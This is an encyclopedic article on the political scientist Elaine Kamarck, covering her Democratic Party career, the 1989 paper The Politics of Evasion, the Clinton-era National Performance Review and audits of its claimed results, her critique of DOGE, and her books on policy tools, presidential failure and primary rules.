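# Elaine Kamarck: from reinventing government to Brookings and writing on AI

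## Kamarck's career in politics, government and research

Elaine Kamarck is an American political scientist who has spent much of a long career working in politics and government. In the 1980s Kamarck helped found the New Democrats, a movement that sought to shift the Democratic Party towards the political centre and helped elect Bill Clinton. From 1993 to 1997 Kamarck ran the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's programme to reform the federal government. Kamarck then took a post at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, and since 2013 has led the Center for Effective Public Management at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Kamarck has written mostly about how government agencies work and how parties choose presidential candidates, and later began writing about disinformation and artificial intelligence.

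### Training and early party work

Brookings' profile *Elaine Kamarck* lists an A.B. from Bryn Mawr College (1972) and an M.A. (1974) and Ph.D. in political science (1986) from the University of California, Berkeley. Kamarck worked for the Democratic Party for much of the time between the two Berkeley degrees. In a 2022 interview with the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, Kamarck described leaving Berkeley with the dissertation unfinished and joining the staff of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national governing body, while Jimmy Carter was president. Kamarck returned to the dissertation after the Democrats lost.

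Kamarck wrote a dissertation on the presidential nominating process, supervised by the political scientist Nelson Polsby. Kamarck had inside knowledge of the Democratic side. For the Republican side, the strategist Lee Atwater referred Kamarck to an aide, Jim Pinkerton, who arranged interviews and explained the party's culture. The dissertation grew into the book *Primary Politics*, first published in 2009.

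After 1968 the Democrats began choosing most convention delegates through primaries and caucuses, under rules that the national party writes and the state parties carry out. Kamarck headed the Compliance Review Commission, which checked the states' plans against those rules, for the 1980 election and into the next cycle. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Elaine Kamarck* also lists a post as director of special projects in Carter's 1980 campaign. Senator Ted Kennedy challenged Carter, the sitting president, for the Democratic nomination that year, and Kamarck traces a centrist approach to politics to that fight. Carter lost the election, and two candidates Kamarck worked for later also lost. Kamarck was director of delegate selection for Walter Mondale in 1984, according to The American Conservative's *How to Win a Presidential Primary*, and worked for Bruce Babbitt, a former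 governor of Arizona, in 1988.

### The Politics of Evasion

In 1989 Kamarck became a senior fellow at the Progressive Policy Institute, the think tank of the Democratic Leadership Council, which was the New Democrats' main organisation. In *White House Adviser Will Join K-School*, a report for the Harvard student newspaper, Alexakis credited Kamarck with founding the institute. But Brookings lists only the fellowship, from 1989 to 1993, which is the safer description.

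The institute published the paper that made Kamarck well known in the party. In that paper, *The Politics of Evasion*, Galston and Kamarck (1989) asked why Democrats had lost five of the previous six presidential elections. William Galston, then at the University of Maryland, had also worked for Mondale. The two argued that Democrats explained each defeat in ways that let the party avoid changing, and they called three of these explanations myths.

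Galston and Kamarck used the term "liberal fundamentalism" for the belief that Democratic presidential nominees lost because they were not liberal enough. Exit polls were evidence against this. Michael Dukakis, who lost in 1988, won 82 percent of liberals and 89 percent of Black voters, compared with 74 and 83 percent for Jimmy Carter, who won in 1976. But Dukakis won only 19 percent of self-described conservatives, compared with Carter's 30 percent. Galston and Kamarck thought the nominating process made this problem worse. Fewer people were voting in Democratic primaries, and those who still did were richer and more liberal. In Florida, the share of adults who voted in them fell from 20.2 percent in 1976 to 13.2 percent in 1988. The remaining voters favoured candidates and issues that put off working-class voters, more of whom then stayed away from the next primary.

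The myth of mobilisation was that the party could win without changing its message if only more people voted. A CBS/*New York Times* poll of non-voters suggested that George Bush would have won by more if everyone had voted. Jesse Jackson, who had sought the nomination in 1984 and 1988, made the narrower claim that unregistered Black voters could have made up Dukakis's losing margin. Galston and Kamarck tested this in 22 states. They calculated how many more Democratic votes there would have been if Black turnout had risen to 52, 62 or 68 percent of the voting-age population and white turnout had stayed the same, then compared the gain with Bush's margin in each state. Dukakis would have gained Illinois and Maryland, and at most Louisiana as well.

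Kamarck has since remembered this test as stronger than it was. In the Niskanen Center interview she described it as assuming that every Black adult had voted for Dukakis, and said that even this would have changed nothing. The figures in the 1989 appendix do not support that. At 68 percent turnout, Georgia, Pennsylvania and South Carolina were each within about a point of switching to Dukakis. Extending the same calculation to full turnout switches those three states as well as California, Texas and Michigan, which would have made him president. Nobody expects full turnout from any group, so the practical conclusion still holds. But it rests less on the arithmetic than on the paper's other argument, that in many states, especially in the South, drives to register Black voters had met with at least as large a mobilisation of white voters.

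Third, Galston and Kamarck argued that Democrats should not take comfort from still controlling Congress, because incumbency was hiding a slow "trickle-down realignment". In 1988, 98 percent of House incumbents won re-election, so few seats could change party until members left, but voters' party identification was already shifting, especially in the South. This argument held up in 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in four decades.

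Galston and Kamarck's remedy was a nominee whom voters trusted on defence and crime and who shared "the moral sentiments of average Americans". Without that trust, they argued, voters would not listen to the party's economic message. They also proposed programmes such as national service, which tie rights to responsibilities, and an end to the litmus tests that prevented debate within the party. Kamarck recalls that the paper drew angry public denunciations and grateful private phone calls.

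Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, took up much of this and won in 1992. It is hard to say how far his victory proves the paper right, because the economy was weak and Ross Perot, running as an independent, drew 19 percent of the vote. Clinton would also have won without any Southern or border state, although Galston and Kamarck had written that gains elsewhere could not make up for losing the whole South.

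In *The New Politics of Evasion*, Galston and Kamarck (2022) returned to the argument and identified three new myths: that people of colour think and act alike, that economics always trumps culture, and that a progressive majority is emerging. They emphasised swing voters because, in seven of the nine states they tabulated, white residents without a college degree outnumbered Black and Hispanic residents combined.

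### The White House and Harvard

Kamarck knew Clinton through the delegate rules, as one of the party's self-described "rules junkies", and joined the administration in March 1993 as senior policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore. Kamarck attributes the job to how the administration divided three of Clinton's campaign issues: health care, welfare reform and reinventing government. Health care went to Hillary Clinton. Welfare reform stayed with the Department of Health and Human Services because it could hardly lose both subjects, which left reinventing government for Gore. Kamarck created and managed the resulting National Performance Review, which aimed to cut internal rules, improve service and reduce the workforce. Kamarck also sat on the administration's welfare reform task force.

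In 1997 Kamarck left for the Kennedy School, telling Alexakis that it was "time to do some reflective work about government". She first ran Visions of Governance for the Twenty-First Century with the school's dean, Joseph Nye, a research project on how the roles of governments, private firms and nonprofit organisations were changing. She also worked on the Innovations in American Government awards, a prize programme for federal, state and local agencies. Brookings describes her role there as faculty adviser, while *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2004), a speaker's biography from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, calls her director. The biography also lists courses on innovation in government, public management and American politics, and a research project with the Central Intelligence Agency on the practice of intelligence in the new century.

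In 2000 Kamarck took leave from Harvard to serve as senior policy adviser to Gore's presidential campaign. Her later outside work included serving in 2012 as Democratic co-chair of the RATE Coalition, an advocacy group for tax reform, and consulting for Third Way, a centrist think tank. Both roles appear in a Harvard disclosure reproduced in *Elaine Kamarck*, a page on the course-listing site Coursalytics.

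### Brookings and the Center for Effective Public Management

Kamarck returned to Washington in January 2013, according to *Brookings Launches Center to Improve Public Management* (2013) in the trade magazine Government Executive. On 24 September 2013, Brookings (2013) announced the Center for Effective Public Management, part of its Governance Studies programme, with Kamarck as founding director. Gore gave the keynote at Brookings' launch forum three days later.

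According to the announcement, the new centre was meant to find and solve "political and governance challenges in 21st century America". This combined Kamarck's two subjects, the working of agencies and the working of parties and elections. Kamarck probably ran the Management and Leadership Initiative at Brookings during 2013, and the centre then absorbed it. *Elaine Kamarck*, a biography from the Boston broadcaster WGBH, calls Kamarck the initiative's director and does not mention the centre. The founding announcement lists the initiative, on the quality of leaders' decisions, as one of the centre's five parts.

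The centre publishes research and runs public events. Its best-known outlet is FixGov, a blog where Brookings scholars and outside contributors diagnose problems in government and politics and propose solutions. At the launch, Brookings promised to draw on suggestions from federal employees. Brookings' *About the Center for Effective Public Management* describes studies of large public bodies such as the Postal Service and the Federal Aviation Administration, a programme on parties, primaries and civic education, and an initiative on corporate governance.

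Biographies give the same current Brookings titles for Kamarck, founding director of the centre and senior fellow in Governance Studies, but differ on whether the Harvard lectureship in public policy is current. Brookings and the Karsh Institute of Democracy's *Elaine Kamarck* list it as current, while the National Academy of Public Administration, which elected Kamarck a member in 2009, lists it as former. Most biographies repeat the same few sentences, so the number supporting each version doesn't settle the question. In 2022 Kamarck mentioned a class "a couple years ago" when "I was teaching at Harvard", which slightly supports the Academy's version. Kamarck began teaching at Harvard in 1997, but these sources don't establish that the post is current.

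### Scholar and party official

Through all of this Kamarck has also held party office. According to Brookings, she has been a member of the DNC and its Rules and Bylaws Committee since 1997. The committee drafts the rules by which states choose convention delegates and recommends which states may vote first. Candidates care a great deal about the order, because early results bring money and press attention or take them away. In July 2026 the DNC (2026) announced that the committee had picked six states, including South Carolina and Nevada, to open the 2028 contest.

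Kamarck was still a member when that work began. The party had appointed a new committee in August 2025 and enlarged it from 31 to 49 seats, according to a returning member's account in DemRulz's *DNC Meeting*. Later that year, the Washington Examiner's *Democrats reopen old wounds with 2028 calendar kickoff* named Kamarck among the members discussing the calendar.

A seat on the DNC also makes its holder a superdelegate, a party leader or elected official who can vote at the convention without being chosen in a primary or caucus. Governors and members of Congress have the same right. Superdelegates have less influence than they once did. In 2020 and 2024 they could vote on the first ballot only if they could not change the outcome, and the committee has chosen the same rule for 2028. Brookings says Kamarck has served at five Democratic conventions. The publisher's note to Kamarck's *Primary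 Politics* lists 2000, 2004 and 2008, so the count of five probably dates from 2016 and has not been updated.

In a statement for the American Political Science Association, Kamarck described a "virtuous circle" in which academic rigour helps a person succeed in public service and that service suggests new research. There is some truth in this, because delegate rules are dense documents produced by bargaining between campaigns, and few academics have had to enforce them on a state party or use them to win a nomination. The American Conservative, no ally of the Democrats, praised *Primary Politics* for the authority that first-hand experience gave it.

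The same experience gives Kamarck a stake in several of the questions that the research is meant to answer. Kamarck favours giving party leaders a larger say in choosing nominees and is one of the people who would have that say. Kamarck is also the best-placed witness to the reinventing government programme and the person with most reason to think well of it. The New Democrats' diagnosis of 1989 came from the think tank of the faction that stood to gain if the party accepted it. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for outside evidence when Kamarck judges whether a rule or reform worked, rather than explains how it came about. The story of how Gore came to take charge of reinventing government also needs some care, because it is Kamarck's recollection almost thirty years later, from the same interview in which Kamarck misdescribed the turnout test.

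## Reinventing government and the dispute over its results

Clinton announced the National Performance Review on 3 March 1993 and gave it six months to examine the whole federal government. Its popular name, reinventing government, came from a 1992 book by David Osborne and Ted Gaebler, who argued that public agencies could borrow methods from business. Kamarck's first task was to find people who could do the work.

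### How the review worked

Kamarck turned first to civil servants, including John Kamensky, who had studied other countries' reforms at Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). She also found Bob Stone, who oversaw military installations at the Defense Department, and Bob Knisely from the Department of Transportation, and suggested that the three brief Gore. Kamensky described the recruitment in a Statecraft interview, *How to Build the '90s DOGE*. DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

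Stone brought props, including a steam trap, a $100 valve that loses about $50 of steam a week once it leaks. Defense buyers waited about a year to build up a bulk order, which brought the price down to $90. The department saved $10 on each valve but could lose $2,600 of steam during the wait. Stone wanted base engineers to buy such parts with a credit card. Gore asked all three men to stay for six months.

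The National Performance Review borrowed about 250 people, mostly career staff, from the agencies, whereas Ronald Reagan's equivalent, the Grace Commission, had relied on 161 corporate executives. According to *The National Performance Review and Other Government Reform Initiatives*, a 2001 history from the Congressional Research Service, 22 teams each studied an agency or group of agencies, and 11 more studied systems that cut across them, such as personnel and budgeting. Kamensky put specialists in each system together with people who had to use it, and they often clashed. Every team presented its findings weekly to a small panel. Gore toured the departments to hear employees' complaints, and he ruled out recommending further study or redrawing organisation charts.

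Gore delivered the report on 7 September 1993. It contained 384 major recommendations and projected savings of $108 billion. The planned job cuts were based on an estimate that about 700,000 employees, one in three, were middle managers or worked in controls such as procurement, budgeting and personnel. The reformers wanted to halve that number by moving 100,000 people to front-line service and eliminating jobs, with an initial target of 252,000 cuts. Simpler rules were supposed to let the smaller control staff handle the work.

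Agencies could carry out many of the recommendations themselves, and Clinton ordered others. One executive order required agencies to identify their customers, survey them and set standards of service. By 1997 some 570 federal organisations together had more than 4,000 standards. Getting recommendations through Congress was harder. In November 1993 the House passed a large package of them by 429 votes to 1, but the Senate took up only a small part of it. Most of the legislation passed separately. A law of March 1994 let agencies offer buyouts of up to $25,000 to employees who left voluntarily, and another that October simplified procurement.

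In *Lessons for the Future of Government Reform*, testimony to a House committee, Kamarck (2013) also credits the movement with a "performance revolution" founded on the Government Performance and Results Act of August 1993, which made agencies set goals and report whether they had met them. The review's staff helped put the law into practice, but the bill predated the review, and William Roth, a Republican senator, had largely developed it.

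Agencies could also apply to run "reinvention laboratories", offices with White House backing to try new methods. More than 340 did so. Radiology departments at veterans' hospitals, for example, built electronic links that reduced the need for doctors on call. The political scientist Donald Kettl led a long Brookings assessment of the whole programme. In *Has Government Been 'Reinvented'?* (2000), he called the laboratories a clear success but thought the small central staff had struggled to gather their lessons for everyone else.

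### The results Kamarck claims

In the 2013 testimony, Kamarck said the programme had cut the federal workforce by 426,200 between January 1993 and September 2000, saved $136 billion and removed the equivalent of 640,000 pages of internal agency rules. Her figures for job cuts and savings are well above the 1993 projections.

Agencies carried out much of what the review recommended. GAO's *Reinventing Government* checked 72 recommendations at ten agencies in 2000, and the agencies reported that they had fully carried out 33 and partly carried out another 30. But GAO could not separate the programme's effects from those of other reforms at the time. Kettl gave the whole effort a B.

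### Kamarck's case for how to cut

Kamarck begins by distinguishing equal cuts across the board from cuts aimed only at waste. Equal cuts are politically easy, but they take as much from good programmes as from bad ones. Cutting only the waste requires detailed study to find it, since two programmes that look like duplicates may do different jobs under different statutes. Some stories about stupid government turn out to be true, but others have a sensible explanation.

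Large fraud totals can also mislead. Social Security was paying $821 billion a year in old-age and retirement benefits, so fraud in one of every thousand payments would come to about $821 million. Kamarck wanted to compare the government's fraud rate with that of similar private businesses before calling the fraud a scandal.

Career staff have to take part in reform because they know which rules waste time and which prevent trouble. The Niskanen Center's *The ghosts of government reform* quotes the 1993 report as describing "good people trapped in bad systems". If that diagnosis is right, dismissing staff leaves the bad systems in place with fewer people to run them.

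Kamarck also wants reformers to go to Congress where the law requires it. Congress creates agencies and tells them what to do, and courts can undo changes that ignore its instructions. Some evidence from the 1990s suggests that legislation also lasts longer. The results act survived, and Congress strengthened it in 2010. By contrast, the administration created three of Gore's "performance-based organisations", which promised measurable results in return for more freedom over staffing and purchasing, and in each case the parent department took back some of that freedom. The Foundation for American Innovation's *To Defeat the Bureaucracy, Embrace Bureaucracy* (2025) similarly concludes that, in the civil service, only the institutional reforms had a lasting effect.

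The case is a good one in principle. The harder question is how far the National Performance Review followed it.

### What auditors, scholars and insiders found

The savings figure has the least support of Kamarck's three totals. GAO's 1999 report on the review, *NPR's Savings*, broke down the roughly $137 billion that the administration was then claiming. About $44.3 billion came from changes at particular agencies and $67.5 billion from government-wide changes such as staff cuts. The other $24.9 billion came from measures that the review had not originated, mostly auctions of wireless licences. GAO examined six of the agency recommendations, which accounted for 22 percent of the total. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had made the estimates, could not document four of the six, worth $21.8 billion.

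At NASA, for example, OMB credited the review with all the budget reductions it expected from 1996 to 2000, about $8.5 billion. But NASA's administrator had begun reforms before the review started, and Congress had capped spending. OMB also appears to have counted up to $1.4 billion of NASA savings twice. Other errors understated the savings, and GAO warned against generalizing from the six recommendations to the rest.

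Kettl's assessment was more favorable. He considered the $54.8 billion from staff cuts reliable, and the procurement savings reasonable but impossible to prove. That makes about $55 billion the best-supported figure, well under half of what Kamarck claims. She repeated the larger total in her 2013 testimony without mentioning the audit.

The job cuts were real, but the end of the Cold War explains many of them. Kettl found that 68.9 percent of the cuts came from the Defense Department, which had employed 44 percent of federal civilians in 1993 and was already shrinking. If the same share applies to Kamarck's total, about 130,000 jobs were cut elsewhere. Kamarck responds that 13 of the 14 departments cut staff, but Kettl found that Commerce, State and Justice had grown. Kamarck leaves out temporary census workers, which may explain the difference over Commerce but not the other two. Still,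 Kettl thought it virtually certain that the large cuts outside Defense would not have happened without the programme, and likely that it had deepened the cuts at Defense.

Paul Light, a scholar of the federal workforce, tried to count everyone whose job depended on federal money. *Pressure to Grow*, published by Brookings in October 2000, reports that contractor jobs fell from 6.07 million in 1993 to 5.55 million in 1999, so there was no overall shift from civil servants to contractors. But over the 1990s six agencies added more contractor jobs than they cut civil service jobs. The clearest case is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which cut 45 percent of its staff in the Clinton years. Most of those employees went straight to a new private company that did the same work for the agency under contract.

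The large growth in contracting came later. The Volcker Alliance's *The True Size of Government* dates the surge in the combined federal, contract and grant workforce to 2002–2010. Kamarck has since moved some way towards Light's concern, writing in 2025 that a future president might conclude that efficiency needs more civil servants.

Kamensky's criticism is more damaging because it comes from inside the programme and concerns its method. In the Statecraft interview he said that "Congress ate dessert first" by cutting staff without simplifying the rules that kept them busy. The buyout law came seven months before the procurement law, which fits his account. When the reformers asked agencies to cut their headquarters, headquarters cut the field offices instead.

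Buyouts made this worse, because employees decided for themselves whether to leave. Kettl found that the government had done little to plan which skills it needed to keep. GAO's *Management Reform* (2000) reported to the Senate that the management control jobs the review had wanted to cut had barely fallen as a share of the workforce. Some agencies reported backlogs and a loss of institutional memory. Kamarck replies that the government had cut 78,000 managers by late 1999. Both statements can be true, because the whole workforce was shrinking, but the government did not halve the control staff as planned.

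The evidence for involving employees is better. In a 1996 survey that Kettl cites, only 20 percent of federal workers said the programme had brought positive change. But in agencies that had made it a top priority, 59 percent of workers thought productivity had improved, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Well-run agencies may have been more willing to take up the programme, so the gap doesn't prove that the programme worked.

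Another criticism, associated with the public administration scholar Ronald Moe, is about law. In the Congressional Research Service's account of the general argument, the Constitution makes the president responsible for faithfully executing the laws, Congress tells agencies what to do, and officials answer to the president and Congress. When agencies hand decisions to entrepreneurial managers or private firms, holding anyone to account becomes harder. Calling citizens customers adds to the problem, because customers can ask for better service but citizens, as the scholar H. George Frederickson put it, "are the owners". The term also fits poorly with the work of tax collectors and safety inspectors, who often have to make people do things they would rather not do.

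Kamarck accepts that agencies that regulate their customers did worse in satisfaction surveys, but argues that the surveys still helped them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learned that people who filed electronically were happier, and began a large campaign to promote electronic filing. This is a good reply where convenience for taxpayers is compatible with enforcing the law, but it doesn't address cases where the two conflict, such as when a taxpayer would prefer to avoid an audit. In 2000, Kettl judged that the IRS had still not balanced service with tax collection.

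Kamarck's broadest claim is that the reforms restored trust in government. In 2013 Kamarck put trust at 21 percent when Clinton took office and 44 percent when he left, and said only that people believed better performance had contributed to the rise. By 2026 Kamarck gave the starting figure as 25 percent and offered the 19-point rise as evidence that the programme had produced better government. But in a 1998 survey, 61 percent did not believe the government had become more efficient. People may have noticed shorter queues without crediting Gore, but the strong economy of those years could also have raised trust.

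### The comparison with DOGE

President Trump created DOGE by executive order in January 2025, and Elon Musk was its first leader. Kamarck has since used it as an example of how not to cut government. In a discussion recorded by Brookings (2025), she reminded listeners that the Clinton administration had also cut government, and objected to what she called Musk's "chainsaw approach".

In June 2025, soon after Musk left, Kamarck proposed tests for judging DOGE in Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025). Four tests measure whether the federal workforce, the number of contracts, total spending and the deficit have shrunk by the time a new president takes office in January 2029. The others concern services, and include whether there were more airline crashes, outbreaks of disease, serious delays in Social Security or veterans' payments, or security disasters linked to the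 cuts.

Kamarck would not predict the size of the workforce, because courts and worried agencies were already bringing people back. She thought spending and the deficit would almost surely not fall, since most of the money goes to citizens through programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Early contract figures are consistent with her view on spending. According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), agencies committed $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, up from $756 billion the year before. However, DOGE existed for only about eight months of fiscal year 2025.

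The article charges that DOGE ignored both the law and the purpose of the agencies. On 14 February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, recent hires with weaker job protection. A federal judge ruled that only an agency could dismiss its own employees. The dismissals included about 350 people at the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and it quickly took back all but about 28.

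A year later, Kamarck (2026), in *The DOGE Time Bombs*, a report for Third Way, named six risks that the cuts had left behind:

- insecure Social Security databases
- expensive and unreliable electricity
- weaker support for air travel
- poorer emergency warning and response
- a greater chance of missing a terrorist attack
- damage to vaccination and mRNA research

Air travel has the clearest figures. The Federal Aviation Administration was short of staff long before DOGE. It lost 1,160 fully certified controllers, about 10 percent, between fiscal years 2012 and 2023, and 20 of its 26 critical facilities were below the agency's own staffing threshold. The Trump administration exempted controllers from its resignation offer, but by May 2025 more than 2,700 other employees had signed up to leave. The downsizing included mechanics, specialists who maintain controllers' communications, and staff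 who prepare their charts. Kamarck points to signs of strain. Airlines cancelled 59,609 flights from US airports in the first half of 2025, 13 percent more than a year earlier. By July there had been more tarmac delays of at least three hours than in all of 2023 and 2024 combined.

These figures show a system under strain, but not that DOGE caused it. The count of cancellations starts in January, before most of the departures, and many of those who resigned were on paid leave until September. A stronger test would compare facilities that lost support staff with similar ones that did not.

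Someone other than DOGE made the decisions behind several of the other risks. Kamarck blames slow flood relief in Texas on a rule that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had to approve any spending above $100,000. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, cancelled the mRNA projects. These may well be bad decisions, but they are evidence against the administration in general more than against DOGE's way of cutting.

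The contrast with the 1990s is also less sharp than Kamarck suggests. Kamarck quotes Gore saying that his team had used a scalpel, but buyouts are a blunt tool, and in 2025 some agencies used the same buyout authority that Congress passed in 1994. Kamarck criticises DOGE for starting before cabinet secretaries were in place. Kamensky recalls that the National Performance Review also drafted its recommendations before most political appointees had arrived, although career staff did the drafting. The review took as a model a Texas programme whose staff "terrorized" agencies to find savings, and Kamensky likens that programme to DOGE. The programme's director came to Washington to oversee the teams studying individual agencies.

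Both efforts also claimed savings that auditors could not confirm. DOGE said it saved $110 billion by ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the grant savings, and found that a defence health contract listed as saving $1.7 billion was still running. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, whereas OMB had met the auditors in 1999 and tried to reconstruct its estimates.

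The National Performance Review and DOGE still differed substantially. The review spent six months studying agencies before making recommendations, relied on their employees, and got its buyouts and procurement changes through Congress. DOGE dismissed people first, often had to call them back, and closed the foreign aid agency without asking Congress to repeal the law that established it.

DOGE's defenders reject the legal objection because they hold that Congress cannot limit the president's control of the executive branch, a view known as the unitary executive theory. Russell Vought, the head of OMB, predicted that the administration would win at the Supreme Court. By 9 June 2025 the administration had lost 196 decisions in district courts and 71 on appeal, but the Supreme Court had let DOGE see the Social Security databases. If the Court accepted the wider theory, much of Kamarck's legal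 case would fail, but the complaint about agencies' missions would still apply.

Musk defended DOGE's speed by saying that it would make mistakes and correct them quickly. Kamarck answers that experts who have left may not come back, though she grants that DOGE's recruits seemed to have computing skills the government lacked. In the 1990s, conservatives also complained that Gore's team asked how government should work but rarely what it should stop doing. Kettl gave the programme a D on that point, and Kamarck agrees that it spent little time on the question.

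The 1990s offer some support for moving fast. Kamarck told Congress in 2013 that someone makes money from every wasteful practice and will fight to keep it, and a slow review gives them time to organise. Kamensky recalls members of Congress resisting the closure of farm offices. A subsidy for mohair, a goat fibre once used in soldiers' gloves and socks, came back after Clinton left office. But DOGE's faster cuts did not always last either. In March 2025 it listed 679 office leases for termination, and by January 2026 it had removed 415 from the list because the government no longer planned to end them.

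## Kamarck's books on government, presidents and primaries

The argument over DOGE is about how to cut the government's workforce. In 2007 Kamarck published a book on the related question of when the government should use its own workforce at all.

### Three ways to carry out a policy

In *The End of Government . . . As We Know It*, Kamarck (2007) argued that the late twentieth-century revolt against government was really a revolt against bureaucracy. Voters wanted lower taxes without getting less from the state. Governments responded by finding new methods of carrying out policy, but gave little thought to which method suited which problem. Kamarck sorted these methods into three types and explained them at a launch event recorded in Brookings' *Making Public Policy Work* (2007).

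"Reinvented government" is the National Performance Review's approach, in which public employees still do the work. Kamarck recommends it for routine work and for anything that involves security or large sums of public money. Issuing passports is one example.

In "government by network", the state pays companies, charities, universities or religious groups to do the work. Kamarck thinks this suits problems that need experimentation, and uses the Cold War as a test. The Soviet Union kept its weapons research inside the state, while the United States, which won the Cold War, also used firms such as Lockheed Martin and universities such as MIT. But the United States was also much richer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using outside researchers.

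In "government by market", the state puts a price on something that had none to change the behaviour of millions of people. Bottle deposits are the simplest example, and a larger one is the market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. As the Harvard Gazette's *Government holds seeds to its own reform* (2007) explains, each business received the right to emit a certain amount. Those that cleaned up quickly could sell their spare permits to slower ones, so total emissions did not rise.

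One policy may need all three, and Kamarck's main example is the welfare reform of the 1990s. Public offices still decided who qualified for benefits, because so much public money was involved, and used computers to reduce errors and fraud. A network of nonprofit and commercial agencies helped people find work, since someone with depression needs different help from someone who cannot read. Most states gave parents child care vouchers to spend where they chose.

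Networks and markets both make it harder to hold anyone to account. A government that pays a hundred organisations cannot watch how each one works, and Kamarck is certain that somebody in any network will misuse the money. If legislators respond to each scandal with more rules, the network loses the flexibility that justified it. In a market, people may exploit its design. Kamarck's example is California's electricity crisis, when Enron and other companies manipulated a badly designed market and the state had brownouts even though there was plenty of power.

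Kettl, who had graded the National Performance Review, praised the book at the launch but doubted that government work could be sorted so neatly. Even passports involve post offices, which hand out the forms, and pharmacies, which take the photographs. His main example was his mother-in-law. The government paid for her nursing care in the last two and a half years of her life, but she never met a government employee. A nursing home, a visiting doctor and a mobile dental office each provided part of her care, and nobody was in charge of all of it.

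Kettl's example is awkward for Kamarck's method of dividing a problem into pieces, because the trouble lay between the pieces. People can also disagree about a single piece. Kamarck told the Harvard Gazette that the government had been right to take over airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Kettl, using the same categories, suggested that the government might have done better to contract out the screening.

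Kamarck agreed that many networks were working badly, and blamed the contracts. Some counties set easy targets for welfare-to-work providers because the nonprofit that held the contract was important to local politicians. Those counties showed little interest in rivals who offered to place twice as many people in jobs. Kamarck wanted someone in government to be accountable for each network's overall results, and thought some contracted work should return to government. Her approach would address Kettl's complaint where one agency pays for the whole network, but it would be harder to apply in nursing care, where the federal and state governments share the cost.

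Kettl also asked why governments did not match tools to problems if doing so made such good sense. Climate policy soon provided an example. Kamarck predicted in 2007 that the next administration would take up global warming, with a market in carbon permits as a leading option. The House passed a bill to create one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Kamarck's *How Change Happens—or Doesn't* (2013) is about the politics that lets some proposals pass and stops others. One reason proposals fail is resistance from people who profit from waste, which Kamarck described to Congress the same year.

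### Presidents and the warnings they miss

A policy that passes can still fail if the agency in charge cannot carry it out. In *Why Presidents Fail And How They Can Succeed Again*, Kamarck (2016) argued that modern presidents spend too much time talking and too little governing. Kamarck wants a "managerial" presidency, in which presidents find out what the government can do before asking it to do something difficult, without running agencies themselves.

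The failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran illustrates Kamarck's argument. The plan required several branches of the military to work together, though critics had said for decades that they couldn't, and it relied on special forces that had been allowed to decay. After the failure, Congress forced the military to reform. Kamarck contrasts the rescue attempt with the successful 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

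HealthCare.gov, the website where people could buy insurance under Barack Obama's health care law, is a harder test of the argument. It barely worked when it opened in October 2013. In the Brookings podcast *Why presidents fail* (2016), Kamarck said there had been decades of reports on the weaknesses of the agency responsible, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. By her count, the agency had spent 15 years on GAO's list of high-risk parts of the government.

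Obama could certainly have known that the agency was stretched. At the 2007 launch, Kettl had pointed out that its staff of just over 4,000 managed about a fifth of the federal budget. But Kettl also said the high-risk list covered programmes prone to fraud, waste and abuse. A place on it was a reason to worry about Medicare's payments, but gave a president little information about whether the agency could build a website.

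Kamarck's approach is also open to hindsight bias, because she starts with failures and looks back for the warnings. A fairer test would include agencies that had equally bad reports and still managed their new tasks. The evidence shows that presidents now travel and speak more than they used to, but not that this is why they miss warnings.

Kamarck's practical claim, which is more modest and easier to defend, is that presidents can make failure less likely, though they cannot rule it out, if the White House tracks which agencies are in trouble and plans how each new initiative will be carried out. Such planning would have helped more with HealthCare.gov than tracking troubled agencies. The administration had more than three years between the law and the launch to check whether the agency had the right people.

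Kamarck traces part of the problem to the way parties choose candidates. Under the old system, a candidate won the nomination by bargaining with other powerful people in the party, which is also much of a president's job. Primaries mainly test whether a candidate can inspire people and do well on television.

The book's own cases make this explanation doubtful. The attacks of 11 September, the Iraq war, the financial crisis and the poor response to Hurricane Katrina all happened under George W. Bush, who had been governor of Texas and had strong support from party leaders. In *Returning Peer Review to the American Presidential Nomination Process*, Kamarck (2018) conceded that both parties' nominees between 1984 and 2008 could probably have won under the old system too. If so, restoring that system would not have prevented most of the failures in the book.

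### How the rules shape a nomination

*Primary Politics* (2009) explains how the present primary system came about. Kamarck argues that since the early 1970s, candidates have tried to change the rules to their own advantage as well as campaigning under them. She revised the book in 2016, 2018 and 2023 for the elections that followed.

The modern rules began with the 1968 Democratic convention, where opponents of the Vietnam War complained that the party had shut them out. The party set up the McGovern–Fraser Commission in response. Together, the commission's rules made delegates reflect what voters wanted, and a primary was a simple way for a state to comply, though no single rule required one. There were three binding primaries before the reforms and 17 by 1976. Republicans changed too, because Democrats controlled most state legislatures and the new primary laws often covered both parties.

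Kamarck describes how Iowa and New Hampshire came to dominate the calendar. The rule for turning votes into delegates matters as much as the order of the states, and Democrats fought over it for twenty years. Some wanted proportional representation, which divides a state's delegates according to the vote, instead of winner-take-all, which gives every delegate to whoever comes first.

Suppose two candidates, Ash and Birch, compete in three states of equal size, each with 100 delegates. Ash narrowly wins the first two and Birch easily wins the third.

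| State | Vote (Ash–Birch) | Delegates, proportional | Delegates, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52%–48% | 52–48 | 100–0 |
| Second | 52%–48% | 52–48 | 100–0 |
| Third | 40%–60% | 40–60 | 0–100 |
| Total | | 144–156 | 200–100 |

With the same votes, Ash leads by 100 delegates under one rule and trails by 12 under the other. The rule also affects how easily a candidate can catch up. A candidate who is 60 delegates behind with 300 left needs 60 percent of the remaining vote under proportional representation, but under winner-take-all could take the lead by winning the next 100-delegate state by one vote. A campaign that expects many narrow wins therefore has good reason to prefer winner-take-all.

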